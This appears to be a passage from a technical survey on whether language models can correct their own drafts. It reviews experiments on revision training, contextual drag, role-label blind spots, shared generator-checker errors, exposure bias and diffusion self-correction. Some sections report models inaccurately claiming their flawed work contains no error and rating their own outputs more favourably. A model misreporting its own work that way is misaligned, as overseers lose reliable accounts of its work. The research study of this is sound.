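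After training on the model's own answers, the gain from revision on AlpacaEval 2 rose to about 17 points. The new drafts are a plausible cause, but the extra batches also brought 15,000 more questions, labels from a reward model and more training. Zeng and colleagues did not train a comparison model on 15,000 more stored pairs. They did try two variations that rule out some explanations:

- Instead of using the reward model, they always labelled the third revision as better than the first answer. The gain was still 13.5 points after one batch and 12.9 after two, so the reward model's labels can't account for the whole increase.
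- They replaced the chains of revisions with independent answers to the same question, still chosen by the reward model. After two batches, the gain was 18.7 points, compared with 17.3 for the usual method. The model could therefore learn to revise its own revisions without seeing any in these batches, although its first answers were somewhat worse.

The exact form of the loss also seems to matter little. When a loss based on the Bradley–Terry model replaced SRPO's squared error, the offline model improved from 19.8 to 27.8 on AlpacaEval 2. Training with a draft in the prompt probably matters more than the equation that makes SRPO independent of μ.

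The maths results are positive but weaker. The offline model gained 4.1 points on MATH and 3.9 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. After two batches of its own answers, it gained only 1.4 and 1.7 points. On the 1,024 MATH problems in the test, 1.4 points is a net gain of about 14 correct answers. Zeng and colleagues do not report how often revision fixed wrong answers or broke correct ones, so the smaller gains could reflect harder remaining errors, more broken answers or fewer wrong drafts to fix.

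A gain on these problems also doesn't prove that a model can find its mistakes. In the same study, a fine-tuned model with no training in revision improved from 18.2% to 29.5% on MATH when it revised its answers. Its first answers were so poor that almost any further attempt might have helped.

### SRPO in a commercial model

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes SRPO's use in a much larger system, a model for businesses with 111 billion parameters. SRPO comes from researchers at the same company, so this is not an independent test. Cohere used the method at two points:

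- For the model's initial training in following instructions, it compared SRPO with DPO, IPO and SLiC, another offline preference method. SRPO did best across its evaluation tasks, and the resulting model became the starting point for specialists in areas such as code and safety.
- After merging the specialists into one model, it used SRPO again in a final "polishing" phase, alternating with online reinforcement learning. Here it averaged the log-probability of each answer over its length, so that differences in length would not distort the loss.

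Cohere lists repeated revision at inference time among SRPO's advantages, but it chose SRPO by comparing training methods, not by comparing answers before and after revision. Its benchmark scores and human ratings are for the finished model, which had also been through many other kinds of training. Command A is therefore good evidence that SRPO is practical at scale, but it provides hardly any evidence about how a model revises its own drafts.

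However, when neither of two answers earned the top rating, Cohere asked annotators to improve the better one, and it included these rewrites in its preference pairs. Such a pair contains an edit of a draft, which a pair of independent answers almost never does. These pairs might teach a reviser to make small corrections instead of starting again, but Cohere does not separate their effect from that of the other pairs.

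### Why summaries may be easier to revise

The evidence for the successes of SRPO, PIT and ARIES has some shared gaps. ARIES was not tested on stored drafts, so its 9.7-point gain could reflect nearly all of the skill it learned or only half of it. None of the three studies asked people to compare drafts with revisions, and only Zeng and colleagues corrected any scores for length. The strongest results also come from summaries and general questions, which are easier to revise than maths for several reasons.

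Almost any summary can be improved, so a reviser rarely needs to decide whether to leave one alone. But for the remainder question, any answer other than 3 is wrong. A reviser that always changes something can therefore do well on summaries and badly on maths, especially when most of its maths drafts are right.

The model can also find the information it needs to improve a summary in the source text. In one example from Choi and colleagues, a Reddit user asks for alternatives to an expensive caffeine supplement, and the revision adds the product's name and monthly cost, both taken from the post. By contrast, the model has to redo a division to find an error in it.

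Unfamiliarity with the drafts probably also matters less for summaries, because stating the main point and adding a specific detail will improve most drafts, whoever wrote them. In maths, the right correction depends on the particular error, so a reviser trained on errors from other sources is more likely to do worse on its own.

A judge comparing two summaries can reward a small improvement, whereas an answer checker gives no credit until the final answer is right. This makes progress easier to achieve and measure on open-ended tasks, but it also gives the reviser more ways to score higher without helping the reader.

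## Experiments on why a model's own wrong drafts are hard to correct

Covariate shift is only one possible reason a reviser fails on its own drafts. A wrong draft in the prompt may make a model more likely to repeat the mistake, whoever wrote the draft. A model may also be less likely to challenge text that the conversation presents as its own. And when revising, it may miss the same mistakes it missed while writing. All three problems could hurt a model that had never trained on stored drafts, and collecting more varied stored drafts might not help with any of them.

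### How a wrong draft affects the next answer

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared how well models solve a problem alone with how well they solve it after reading a wrong solution. They tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks covering competition maths, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. The drafts for each task came from the three open-weight models that did best on it. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems on which those three had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. The prompt told the model to check the draft step by step, say whether it was correct, and then give a correct solution. Each model answered each problem 16 times.

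| Model | AIME 2024, alone | With a wrong draft | AIME 2025, alone | With a wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 78.4% | 61.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 51.9% | 18.8% |

Every draft in this test is wrong, so a model's accuracy after reading one is also the share of drafts it fixes. GPT-OSS-20B fixed 17.5% of the AIME 2024 drafts, but its accuracy on the same problems without a draft was 51.9%. The two maths subsets contain only 10 and 13 problems, but GPT-OSS-20B did about as badly on larger sets. Its accuracy fell from 47% to 17% on 132 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and from 78% to 42% on 653 number puzzles.

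GPT-OSS-20B wrote none of these drafts. GPT-OSS-120B wrote some of the drafts for three of the maths competitions, where its accuracy fell by 9 to 12.5 points. On AIME 2024, where other models wrote all the drafts, its accuracy fell by 22.5 points. These results give no sign that a model's own drafts do more damage. Because the problems differ, the results don't show that such drafts do less damage either. Contextual drag can explain why revising a wrong draft is often worse than starting again, but not why a reviser would do worse on its own drafts than on another model's.

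Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to see whether the new answers resembled the drafts. In this game, the player combines four numbers into an expression equal to 24. Each expression forms a tree, with numbers at the tips and operations at the branching points. The distance between two trees is the smallest number of nodes one must add, remove or relabel to turn the first into the second. With 2, 4, 7 and 8, for example, the wrong draft (8 − 4) × (7 − 2) is one change away from (8 + 4) × (7 − 2), which is also wrong. The draft is several changes away from the solution 7 × 4 − 8 ÷ 2.

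On average, answers written after reading a wrong draft were closer to that draft than answers written without seeing one. The difference remained when Cheng and colleagues deleted the part of the prompt that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas. Together with the lower accuracy, this suggests that the models were following the draft's approach even as they tried to write something new. Closeness alone isn't a failure, since a good repair may also stay close to its draft.

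Telling models that the draft was wrong helped some but not others. The prompt stated repeatedly that the draft's final answer was incorrect and warned against copying it. On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B still scored 17.5%, and GPT-OSS-120B dropped further, from 43.8% to 25.0%. Nemotron-32B recovered more than half of its loss, rising from 67.5% to 76.9%. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions, five of the six models did better with the draft and the warning than with no draft, probably because the warning ruled out one option.

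Cheng and colleagues also analysed just the cases in which the model had declared the draft incorrect. In these cases, the two Nemotron models did better on all four maths competitions than they had without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B reached only 28.5% on AIME 2024. This selection should favour the model, since it is more likely to recognise a wrong draft when it can solve the problem. GPT-OSS-20B's low score is therefore good evidence that rejecting a draft and escaping its influence are separate skills.

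The same model got worse when it repeatedly revised its own work. It first answered without a draft, and each answer then became the next draft, whether right or wrong. Average accuracy gradually declined over 16 such runs, while a majority vote became steadily more accurate as it included more independent answers. Cheng and colleagues had not trained the model on stored drafts, so repeated revision can fail even without the mismatch that such training creates.

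They tried three remedies, which helped in most cases but did not reliably restore the accuracy that models had without a draft:

- **Revise:** the model first rewrites the draft, then solves the problem with the rewritten draft in its prompt. On GPQA, this raised GPT-OSS-20B from 17% to 33%, compared with 47% without a draft.
- **Filter:** the model writes a plan before seeing the draft, keeps only the correct steps that fit the plan, and then solves the problem. This raised the GPQA score to 44%.
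- **Fallback training:** Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 40,000 right and 40,000 wrong drafts from several open-weight models. The target for a wrong draft was a verdict of "incorrect" followed by a solution written without the draft. For a right draft, it was a verdict of "correct" followed by the draft's answer.

The first two at least double the computation, which could instead be used for another independent attempt. When the draft was wrong, fallback training raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 17.5% to 40.6%, but by only 2 to 7 points on the other three competitions. It also made the model worse at using correct drafts. Training a reviser to start afresh may therefore lead it to fix more wrong drafts but also break more correct ones.

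### Errors in the user's turn and in the model's

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the model's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Ken Tsui tested whether the label affects correction by placing the same wrong answer in the user's turn or the model's. If the user's message contains the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and the answer 3, a model will usually correct it. If the 3 appears at the start of the model's own reply, the model may end its turn without correcting it.

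Tsui tested 14 models that either had no reasoning training or had reasoning switched off. The table shows the average share of cases in which they reached the right answer.

| Source of the errors | In the user's turn | In the model's turn | In the model's turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions with planted errors | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School maths with errors planted by GPT-4.1 | 88% | 18% | 80% |
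| Harder maths with genuine errors by language models | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Tsui defines the *blind spot* as one minus the ratio of a model's accuracy when the error is in its own turn to its accuracy when the error is in the user's turn. The blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models could correct many of these errors but often didn't try.

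However, the two conditions differ in more than attribution. The model has to write a new reply after an error in the user's turn, but it can just stop after an error in its own. Tsui notes that the design can't separate the role label from the position in the conversation, and limits the claim to conversational role, not authorship. A request to revise also opens a new reply and asks the model to reconsider, so it does much of what "Wait" does. The blind spot in revision is therefore probably smaller than 64.5%.

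Tsui attributes the blind spot to the data used in post-training. In most of the ordinary instruction datasets in the study, the median example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a correction. One of these datasets is UltraFeedback, which supplied stored pairs for ARIES and for SRPO's tests on general questions. The fine-tuning mentioned earlier, which closed 76% of the gap for Llama 3.1 8B, used only 5,306 examples with many corrections. More than 98% of those examples were not about maths, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of reconsidering.

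Part of that 76% comes from the way the blind spot is measured, since it also shrinks when a model gets worse at correcting errors in the user's turn. On school maths, fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on errors in its own turn from 2% to 36%, but lowered its accuracy on errors in the user's turn from 65% to 56%. If accuracy on the user's errors had stayed at 65%, the blind spot would have fallen from 97% to 44% instead of to 35%, so most of the improvement is real.

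Tsui also found a trace of the role label in the internal activity of two models. The average difference in a model's activity between the two conditions gives a direction. Subtracting that direction while Llama 3.1 8B processed an error in its own turn raised its accuracy on school maths from 2% to 31%, while subtracting a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. Adding "Wait" barely changed the activity along the role-label direction, so it must work in some other way.

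Models trained to reason at length showed little or no blind spot. For example, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning corrected 92% of school-maths errors when they appeared in its own turn and 89% when they appeared in the user's. Such a role effect may therefore matter less for current systems than for older revisers such as those of Choi and colleagues.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) came closer to an ordinary request for revision by asking the model to audit its work in every condition. They put a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's reasoning. In every condition except the baseline, they then repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool's output or a stored memory. The model explicitly rejected the claim more often when it was repeated, with increases of 23 to 93 percentage points and significant effects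 in 10 of 12 settings. GPT-4o, for instance, rejected 40% of the claims at baseline and 90% when a user message repeated them.

But the baseline did not repeat the claim, so the repetition also showed the model where to look. In a follow-up with one model, Chen and colleagues found that setting the claim apart without a role label produced part of the effect, and that adding the label increased it. Their score counts only explicit rejections, but models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error. Relabelling did not improve final accuracy, so it could have almost no benefit for a user who reads only the revised answer.

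Other comparisons of this kind give mixed results. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found in cross-model tests that models rate their own outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models. But hiding the authorship by opening a new session made little difference in *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), which had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors planted in 30 programs, documents and scripts. The score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were right, was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could be due to chance. A second review in the original session, with the first still visible, scored 21.7%.

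### Errors that the model has already missed

Most of the errors in these role experiments were planted, whereas a model's finished answer contains only the errors it didn't correct while writing. Suppose a model makes 100 arithmetic slips and 100 misreadings of the question, and corrects 90% of the slips but only 10% of the misreadings as it writes. Its finished answers then contain 10 slips and 90 misreadings. If it catches errors at the same rates when it revises, it will catch 9 of each, or 18% of the remaining errors. On a test with equal numbers of planted slips and misreadings, the same model would catch 50%.

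In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui took mistakes that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in the user's turn. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the dataset. Moving natural errors to the user's turn therefore led the models to correct some of them, but far fewer than the results on planted errors would suggest.

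Two of the models, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, corrected 66% and 58% of the genuine maths errors from other models' solutions (the last row of the table above), but only 6% of their own. Harder problems explain some of this gap, since removing the two sources of the hardest problems raised the rates for their own errors to 10.5% and 12.5%. The role label can't explain the rest, because every error was in the user's turn. As with Kumar and colleagues' programs, the models could probably solve many of the problems that others had failed.

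Reasoning models show a similar gap. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of three models derived from DeepSeek-R1. On school maths, the models gave the right final answer in 55–78% of cases even though the reasoning had carried the mistake through to its conclusion. Without planted mistakes, they recovered on 7–11% of the questions where their reasoning was wrong, which was at most 1.9% of all questions.

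### Errors that a generator and its checker share

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models that answer questions about medical images, and ruled out poor checking in general as the only reason the models miss their own errors. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a new session and without knowing which model had written them. The analysis accounted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were.

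All six checkers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. For example, a checker that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept 78% of its own at the low end of that range and 93% at the high end. The checkers didn't know who had written the answers, so a role label can't explain the difference. Covariate shift from revision training can't explain it either, because Jin and colleagues used the models without further training.

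The models also tended to repeat their mistakes when they couldn't see the draft. When Jin and colleagues hid a wrong answer and asked the model the question again, the new answer matched or was compatible with the original error in 79% of cases. Some repetition is inevitable because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, but the result suggests that the models often misread the image in the same way each time, and that starting afresh does little to fix this. When each model used its own verdicts as feedback in a five-turn loop, only 1.5–5.9% of initially wrong answers ended up right, depending on the dataset.

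A narrower check worked somewhat better. Jin and colleagues had the model identify the smallest visual difference between its answer and a competing one, then look for that difference without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also rejected 12% of the right ones. A reviser may do better by testing one specific detail than by judging its whole answer again.

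Medical images may be an extreme case, because a model can't check what it sees by logic, but text shows signs of the same problem. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 21 models and found that better solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family, and slightly less likely to accept those from other families. Part of the difficulty is that a strong model's mistakes are hard for any checker to catch, including the model itself. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 generators with 15 checkers and found that strong generators' wrong solutions tend to be internally consistent, while weak generators' wrong solutions often contain contradictions.

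Repeated checking can't remove errors that the checker always accepts. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each error its own probability of acceptance. Suppose a checker always accepts 20% of a generator's errors and has a 50% chance of accepting each of the others. One check lets through 60% of the errors and five let through 22.5%, but more checks can't bring the figure below 20%. That minimum depends on the generator, so the paper argues that developers must measure it on the generator's own errors, not on synthetic ones or another model's.

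### Tests of models from 2026

The newest models tested in *Contextual Drag* are GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025. More recent tests suggest that frontier models can often improve their own answers, but those tests don't separate the possible causes of failure.

In *SIRIS* (2026), 13 models judged whether a recommendation from a faulty simulator still held, then reviewed their own judgements. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, both from the second half of 2026, improved mainly by restoring valid recommendations they had initially abandoned. Among slightly older models, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, a net gain of 21, whereas the closely related GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of 2.

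A short wrong hint rarely changes a frontier model's answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested tentative suggestions from a user, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." Wrong suggestions influenced frontier models' answers in 0.6–5.9% of cases on trivia and 3.1–11.8% on questions about common misconceptions. A full draft with several steps of plausible reasoning could have a larger effect.

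Models still seem to have difficulty noticing mistakes they have just made. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), models worked on problems with invented laws of physics and then assessed their own work. In 22 of the 30 trials that contained a failure, the model claimed it had made no error. With so few trials, the true rate could be quite different, and the test didn't include other models' errors for comparison.

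### An experiment to separate the causes

Tsui varied the role label, and Jin and colleagues varied the author. Neither compared a reviser before and after training on stored drafts, which is the comparison needed to measure covariate shift. A fuller experiment would have five steps:

1. Choose questions that every source of drafts sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.
2. For each question, collect a right and a wrong draft from each of three authors: the source of the training drafts, a similarly skilled model that is absent from the training data, and the model itself.
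3. Show each draft once as the user's text and once as the model's own, always with the same request to revise it.
4. Have the model answer each question without a draft as well.
5. Run all of this on the reviser before and after it trains on stored drafts, using the same test drafts both times.

Three authors, two labels and two levels of correctness give 12 combinations. Comparing accuracy after a wrong draft with accuracy without one measures contextual drag. Comparing identical drafts under the two labels measures the effect of role. The right drafts make it possible to measure the break rate. Without it, a model that rejects everything in the user's turn would look like an excellent reviser. The right drafts also help detect behaviour collapse, which would lower both the fix rate and the break rate for every author.

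Separating shared errors from covariate shift is harder, because a model's own drafts may be both unfamiliar and difficult for it. This is why the experiment needs a third author. The following fix rates are made up, with the label held constant:

| Author of the wrong draft | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the stored drafts | 40% | 60% |
| Model absent from the training data | 40% | 48% |
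| The model itself | 20% | 22% |

Before training, the model fixes errors in its own drafts half as often as errors in drafts from other sources. The stored drafts can't have caused that gap, so shared errors are the natural explanation. Training adds 20 points on drafts from the familiar source but only 8 on drafts from the unfamiliar one, a difference that covariate shift would explain. The gain on the model's own drafts is only 2 points, 6 fewer than on the unfamiliar source. Either the model's own drafts are even less like the stored ones, or the model can't detect the errors in them however much it is trained.

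Training another copy on the model's own wrong drafts would help decide between these explanations. If its fix rate on new drafts of this kind rose well above 22%, the original training data had not covered such drafts well enough. If the rate barely changed, more stored drafts would probably not have helped either.

Kumar and colleagues' coding results resemble part of this table. The gap between results on another model's programs and on the model's own was 30 points before training and 50 after. The problems also changed in their comparison, which complicates it. The proposed experiment would avoid this.

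The first step leaves out of the full comparison any question that the model always gets wrong, because the model has no right draft of its own for it. Shared errors should be most common on these questions, so they need a separate analysis that uses only wrong drafts.

Revision can also raise a model's score without changing any of its answers. In *The Calibration Floor* (2026), revision raised the measured accuracy of the model Hy3 by 8 points on school maths and 27.5 points on MMLU. But when both the draft and the revision contained a readable answer, the answer never changed. Many of the drafts had probably run out of space before stating an answer, which the revision then supplied.

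The experiment would also need about 290 wrong drafts in each group to detect a difference between fix rates of 20% and 30% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. Chen and colleagues had 30 cases per setting, enough to detect the very large effects of relabelling but too few for a difference of this size.

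## Experiments on exposure bias in text generation

Researchers worried about a similar mismatch within a single piece of text long before chat models revised their answers. A language model is trained to predict each word of a reference text from the reference words before it, a procedure called *teacher forcing*. In use, it continues from its own words instead. This mismatch is called exposure bias. If a captioning model writes "a brown" where every reference caption has "a dog", its next word depends on a beginning that may never have appeared in training.

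Researchers feared that one error would lead to another. In a popular version of the argument, each word has a probability e of being wrong, so a text of n words is entirely right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 1% and n = 500, that is less than 1%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the formula is accurate only if errors are independent, and cites evidence that error rates can fall partway through a text. In experiments, the effect of exposure bias has varied widely with the model and the measure.

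### Scheduled sampling

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) tried to reduce exposure bias by mixing the model's own words into its training. For each word, the training program randomly chooses whether to show the model the true previous word or the model's own guess. The model sees mostly true words at first and more of its own guesses later.

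They trained small recurrent networks, then the standard text generators, on 75,000 captioned images and tested them on 5,000 others. BLEU-4 and CIDEr measure how much a caption overlaps with captions written by people.

| Previous word during training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Always the true word | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Sometimes a random word | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| Sometimes the model's own word | 30.6 | 92.1 |
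| Always the model's own word | 11.2 | 49.7 |

Training the model on its own words helped, but some of the benefit came from noise of any kind. Training it on random words instead produced about a fifth of the gain on BLEU-4 and about half of the gain on CIDEr. On a second task, parsing sentences into grammatical trees, scheduled sampling raised the F1 score from 86.5 to 88.1. Because this task had only 40,000 training examples, Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether scheduled sampling had reduced the mismatch between training and generation or just the network's tendency to memorise its training data.

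The failure in the last row probably comes from the training targets. Suppose the reference is "a dog runs" and the model has written "a brown". The target for the next word is still "runs", so the model learns to write "a brown runs". An occasional example like this does little harm, but if every earlier word is the model's own, the earlier words do little to predict the target. In DAgger, the expert would instead choose a word that fits what the model has written. Revisers mostly avoid this problem because a correct answer is a sensible target whatever the draft contains, so the failure is not a reason to avoid training them on their own drafts.

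### Recovery without special training

If a model's own words damage what it writes next, replacing them with words from real text should help. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*), tested this with models trained on Wikipedia. They gave a model the first 20 words of an article, followed by 20 to 60 words from either the real article or the model itself. They then compared the next 20 words the model wrote in each case.

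The model's automatic scores for quality and diversity were less than 1% better when it continued real text instead of its own. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave continuations of 60 words of real text 3.61 for quality and 3.93 for consistency with the context. They gave continuations of 60 of the model's own words 3.59 and 3.80. Neither gap clearly widened as the earlier text got longer, so errors didn't seem to accumulate.

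The model also coped with much worse input. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of the real text, BLEU was 6–10% better with the unshuffled version. But this difference shrank as the model generated more text, an effect they call *self-recovery*.

In these experiments, a model recovers if it returns to fluent text, even if that text is false. In one example, the model continues its own account of an air force officer by having him fly Japanese Zero fighters after the war. The sentence reads well enough, and the raters judged grammar and logic, so they did not need to check whether it was true. In a maths solution, continuing fluently from a wrong step would not be recovery. He et al. also note that a model could pass their test by ignoring everything it had written.

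### Measuring the accumulated error

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They treated word-by-word generation as imitation learning and measured how much error accumulated in the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters). The expert was a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia, and the loss at each word was the KL divergence between the expert's predictions and the model's.

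Let ε be the average loss per word when the model continues real text, and R the total loss over l words when it continues its own. Without accumulation, R would be lε, so they define

excess error = (R − lε) / lε.

They measured this on completions of 20,000 Wikipedia passages. The excess was 61% when the model always chose the most probable word, and 70% with beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence. It was 39% with ordinary sampling and 25% with more random sampling. The method of choosing words doesn't affect ε, so these differences come from the text that each method led the model to write. When the model always chose the most probable word, it often got stuck in a loop, and in one example it kept repeating a sentence about a naval blockade.

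Arora and colleagues describe the total error as growing nearly quadratically, like the worst-case bound for behaviour cloning, but the error they measured was much smaller than the bound. The bound allows a total of l times lε, which is hundreds of times lε for their longer completions. The measured total was at most 1.7 times lε.

He and colleagues ran a similar test with ordinary sampling and found a much smaller effect. The distance between the model's predictions and the true ones was at most 3% greater on the model's own text than on real text. Both results may be right. He and colleagues looked at shorter passages, and their model was trained on text from the same model that supplied the "true" predictions, whereas GPT-2 was not trained on the articles used to train Arora and colleagues' expert. KL divergence also has no upper limit, so a few words to which the model assigns very low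 probability can dominate the total.

The measure remains in use. *DistillLens* (2026) applies a modified version to small models that learn to imitate larger ones.

### Models that rewrite a whole text

Revision has a closer parallel in translation models that write a complete sentence and then change it over several passes. *Levenshtein Transformer* (Gu, Wang and Zhao, 2019) describes a model that deletes words, decides where to add new ones, and fills the gaps. Its training drafts include words it inserted itself, so it practises deleting its own mistakes.

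When Gu and colleagues removed those drafts and used only artificially damaged ones, BLEU on Romanian–English translation fell from 33.0 to 31.8, even though the training loss for deletion was about five times lower (0.037 instead of 0.202). The artificial errors were presumably easier to spot, so the model reached a lower loss but learned less that was useful.

Savinov, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Step-unrolled Denoising Autoencoders for Text Generation*, found a far larger effect. Their model, SUNDAE, starts from random words and rewrites the entire sentence in each pass. Each training example has three steps:

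1. Replace some words of a reference translation with random ones.
2. Have the model repair the result.
3. Train the model to recover the reference from both the damaged text and its own attempted repair.

With both kinds of draft, SUNDAE scored 26.6 BLEU on English–German translation. Without its own attempted repairs, it scored 11.2.

SUNDAE depends on training with its own drafts more than most revisers would. After the first pass, its drafts no longer look like reference text with random words mixed in. In one German–English example, the first pass produces "that which I I stronger", and two more passes change it to "from which I emerged stronger". Doubled words are typical when a model chooses every word at once, but random replacement rarely creates them. A stored answer by a person or another language model is much more like a reviser's own draft than random words are. The Levenshtein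 Transformer's performance fell far less when it trained without its own drafts, perhaps partly because it needs only two or three passes.

SUNDAE also gives some reason for optimism about repeated revision. Training on the output of a single pass was enough for a model that made up to 32 passes when generating text, and adding drafts from a second pass to the training did not raise the score.

### Translations from other systems

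Automatic post-editors correct another system's translations, so the drafts they revise contain real mistakes instead of artificial ones. Gu and colleagues tested their model as a post-editor without training it on the other systems' output. This reverses the usual question, because the model had been trained on its own drafts and had to correct unfamiliar ones.

| Source of the drafts | BLEU before | BLEU after |
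|---|---|---|
| Romanian–English, phrase-based system | 27.5 | 30.1 |
| Romanian–English, neural system | 26.2 | 28.0 |
| English–German, phrase-based system | 15.4 | 16.5 |
| English–Japanese, neural system | 37.7 | 39.4 |
| English–German, with human corrections as the reference | 62.5 | 59.6 |

The model improved weak translations from systems it had never seen, but made the drafts in the last row worse. Those drafts needed only a few changes, and the reference was a person's light edit of the draft, so even a good new translation would lose points. After fine-tuning on such edits, the model raised the score to 70.1. It may therefore have made the drafts worse more because it hadn't learned how much to change than because it had difficulty with another system's mistakes.

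*Ladder* (2024) describes a model designed to refine translations from any system. The 2-billion-parameter version also improved its own first translations in all eight language directions tested, although the gains shrank with each round of refinement. The improvement was measured with COMET, an automatic quality score, so readers might not notice it.

Better drafts are also harder to improve, even for a post-editor trained on similar drafts. Post-editors worked well on older statistical translations, but *Can Automatic Post-Editing Improve NMT?* (2020) found that they needed many more human corrections to notably improve neural ones. *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* (2019) reported gains in all six target languages it studied, but the size of the gains depended on the quality of the original translation.

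Models are still trained to revise another system's drafts. For Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026), one internal system wrote the drafts and a stronger language model corrected them. As with summaries, this may be less risky for translation than for maths, because language models tend to polish the whole translation instead of correcting particular mistakes. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) found that refinement changed 21–25% of the words in literary translations by DeepSeek-V3. The model's confidence in a word when it wrote the draft barely predicted whether that word would change.

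### Text diffusion models

Text diffusion models have renewed interest in the problem. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at a time. In the standard version, it can't change a word once it has filled the blank. It learns from reference texts with some words hidden, so the visible words are always correct during training, but when it generates text they are its own guesses.

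*MemDLM* (2026) measures exposure bias by dividing a model's loss on its own partly finished texts by its loss on reference texts with the same share of blanks. For a standard model, this ratio rises steeply as generation proceeds. However, both losses measure how well the model predicts the reference text. If the model has begun a good paraphrase, the reference words may no longer fit, and the ratio then rises even though the model has made no error.

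Developers have tried to teach these models to correct themselves by replacing some visible words with random ones during training. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) shows why that may not be enough. Replacing "France" with "banana" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower leaves the model unsure, with a 33% probability for "Eiffel", but replacing it with "Japan" leads the model to predict "Tokyo" with 91% confidence. A model's own mistakes are usually more like "Japan" than "banana". *RIV* (2025) adds that artificial errors can far outnumber the more valuable logical ones in the training data.

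Yao's experiment on a model's own wrong guesses did not compare them with random errors. Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *Learn from Your Mistakes*. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA on the same data in three ways. In their own method, ProSeCo, the model fills every blank in a partly hidden reference text, then learns to turn the result back into the reference. The current version of the model writes these drafts throughout training. When generating text, the trained model can alternate between filling blanks and correcting the whole text.

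| Training | HumanEval (code) | GSM8K (maths) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.5% | 88.9% | 46.6% |
| With random wrong words | 64.0% | 89.0% | 48.5% |
| With the model's own errors | 69.5% | 91.4% | 52.0% |
| Own errors, plus correction steps in use | 72.6% | 92.2% | 55.1% |

Training the model on its own errors helped more than training it on random ones in all three tests. Extra training alone does not explain this, because a standard model trained for twice as many steps still did worse than ProSeCo. But most of the improvement in the table appeared before the model used any correction steps, so training on its own errors had made it better at writing the initial text, perhaps because it could cope with small mistakes while writing. On MBPP, correction steps helped much more, raising accuracy from 57.4% to 69.3%.

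The standard model failed to correct its errors even when Schiff and colleagues added the same correction steps, which let it overwrite words, because it had never learned to change a visible word. Erasing doubtful words and filling the blanks again did not help on these tests either, and it lowered the standard model's HumanEval score to 56.1%. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) explains that this method relies on the model's current confidence and does not train the model to correct errors.

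Another possible remedy is to stop the model from copying its draft, as it does in behaviour collapse. A reviser that sees its whole draft can always repeat it. *Empowering Masked Diffusion Models to Self-Correct with Leave-One-Out Transformers* (2026) instead trains a model to predict each word only from the other words.

### How far the analogy holds

A word-by-word generator can't delete its mistakes. It can only add a correction or steer back to the subject, and the mistake stays in the text it continues. A reviser can leave the mistake out of its next answer, so its errors don't necessarily accumulate in the same way. But the failure of the standard diffusion model shows that a model might not leave out its mistakes unless it has been trained to.

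The size of the effect in generators is also weak evidence of its size in revisers. The 61% that Arora and colleagues reported built up over hundreds of words, whereas a reviser usually works for a few rounds and may receive an unfamiliar draft in the first round.

The ablations suggest that a model should practise on realistic mistakes, but they mostly compare its own mistakes with random noise. Stored answers from people or other models lie somewhere between the two. None of these experiments compares a reviser trained on such answers with an otherwise identical one trained on its own drafts, so they can't show how much skill a typical preference-trained reviser loses when it revises its own drafts. *Ladder*'s results suggest that it can keep at least some.

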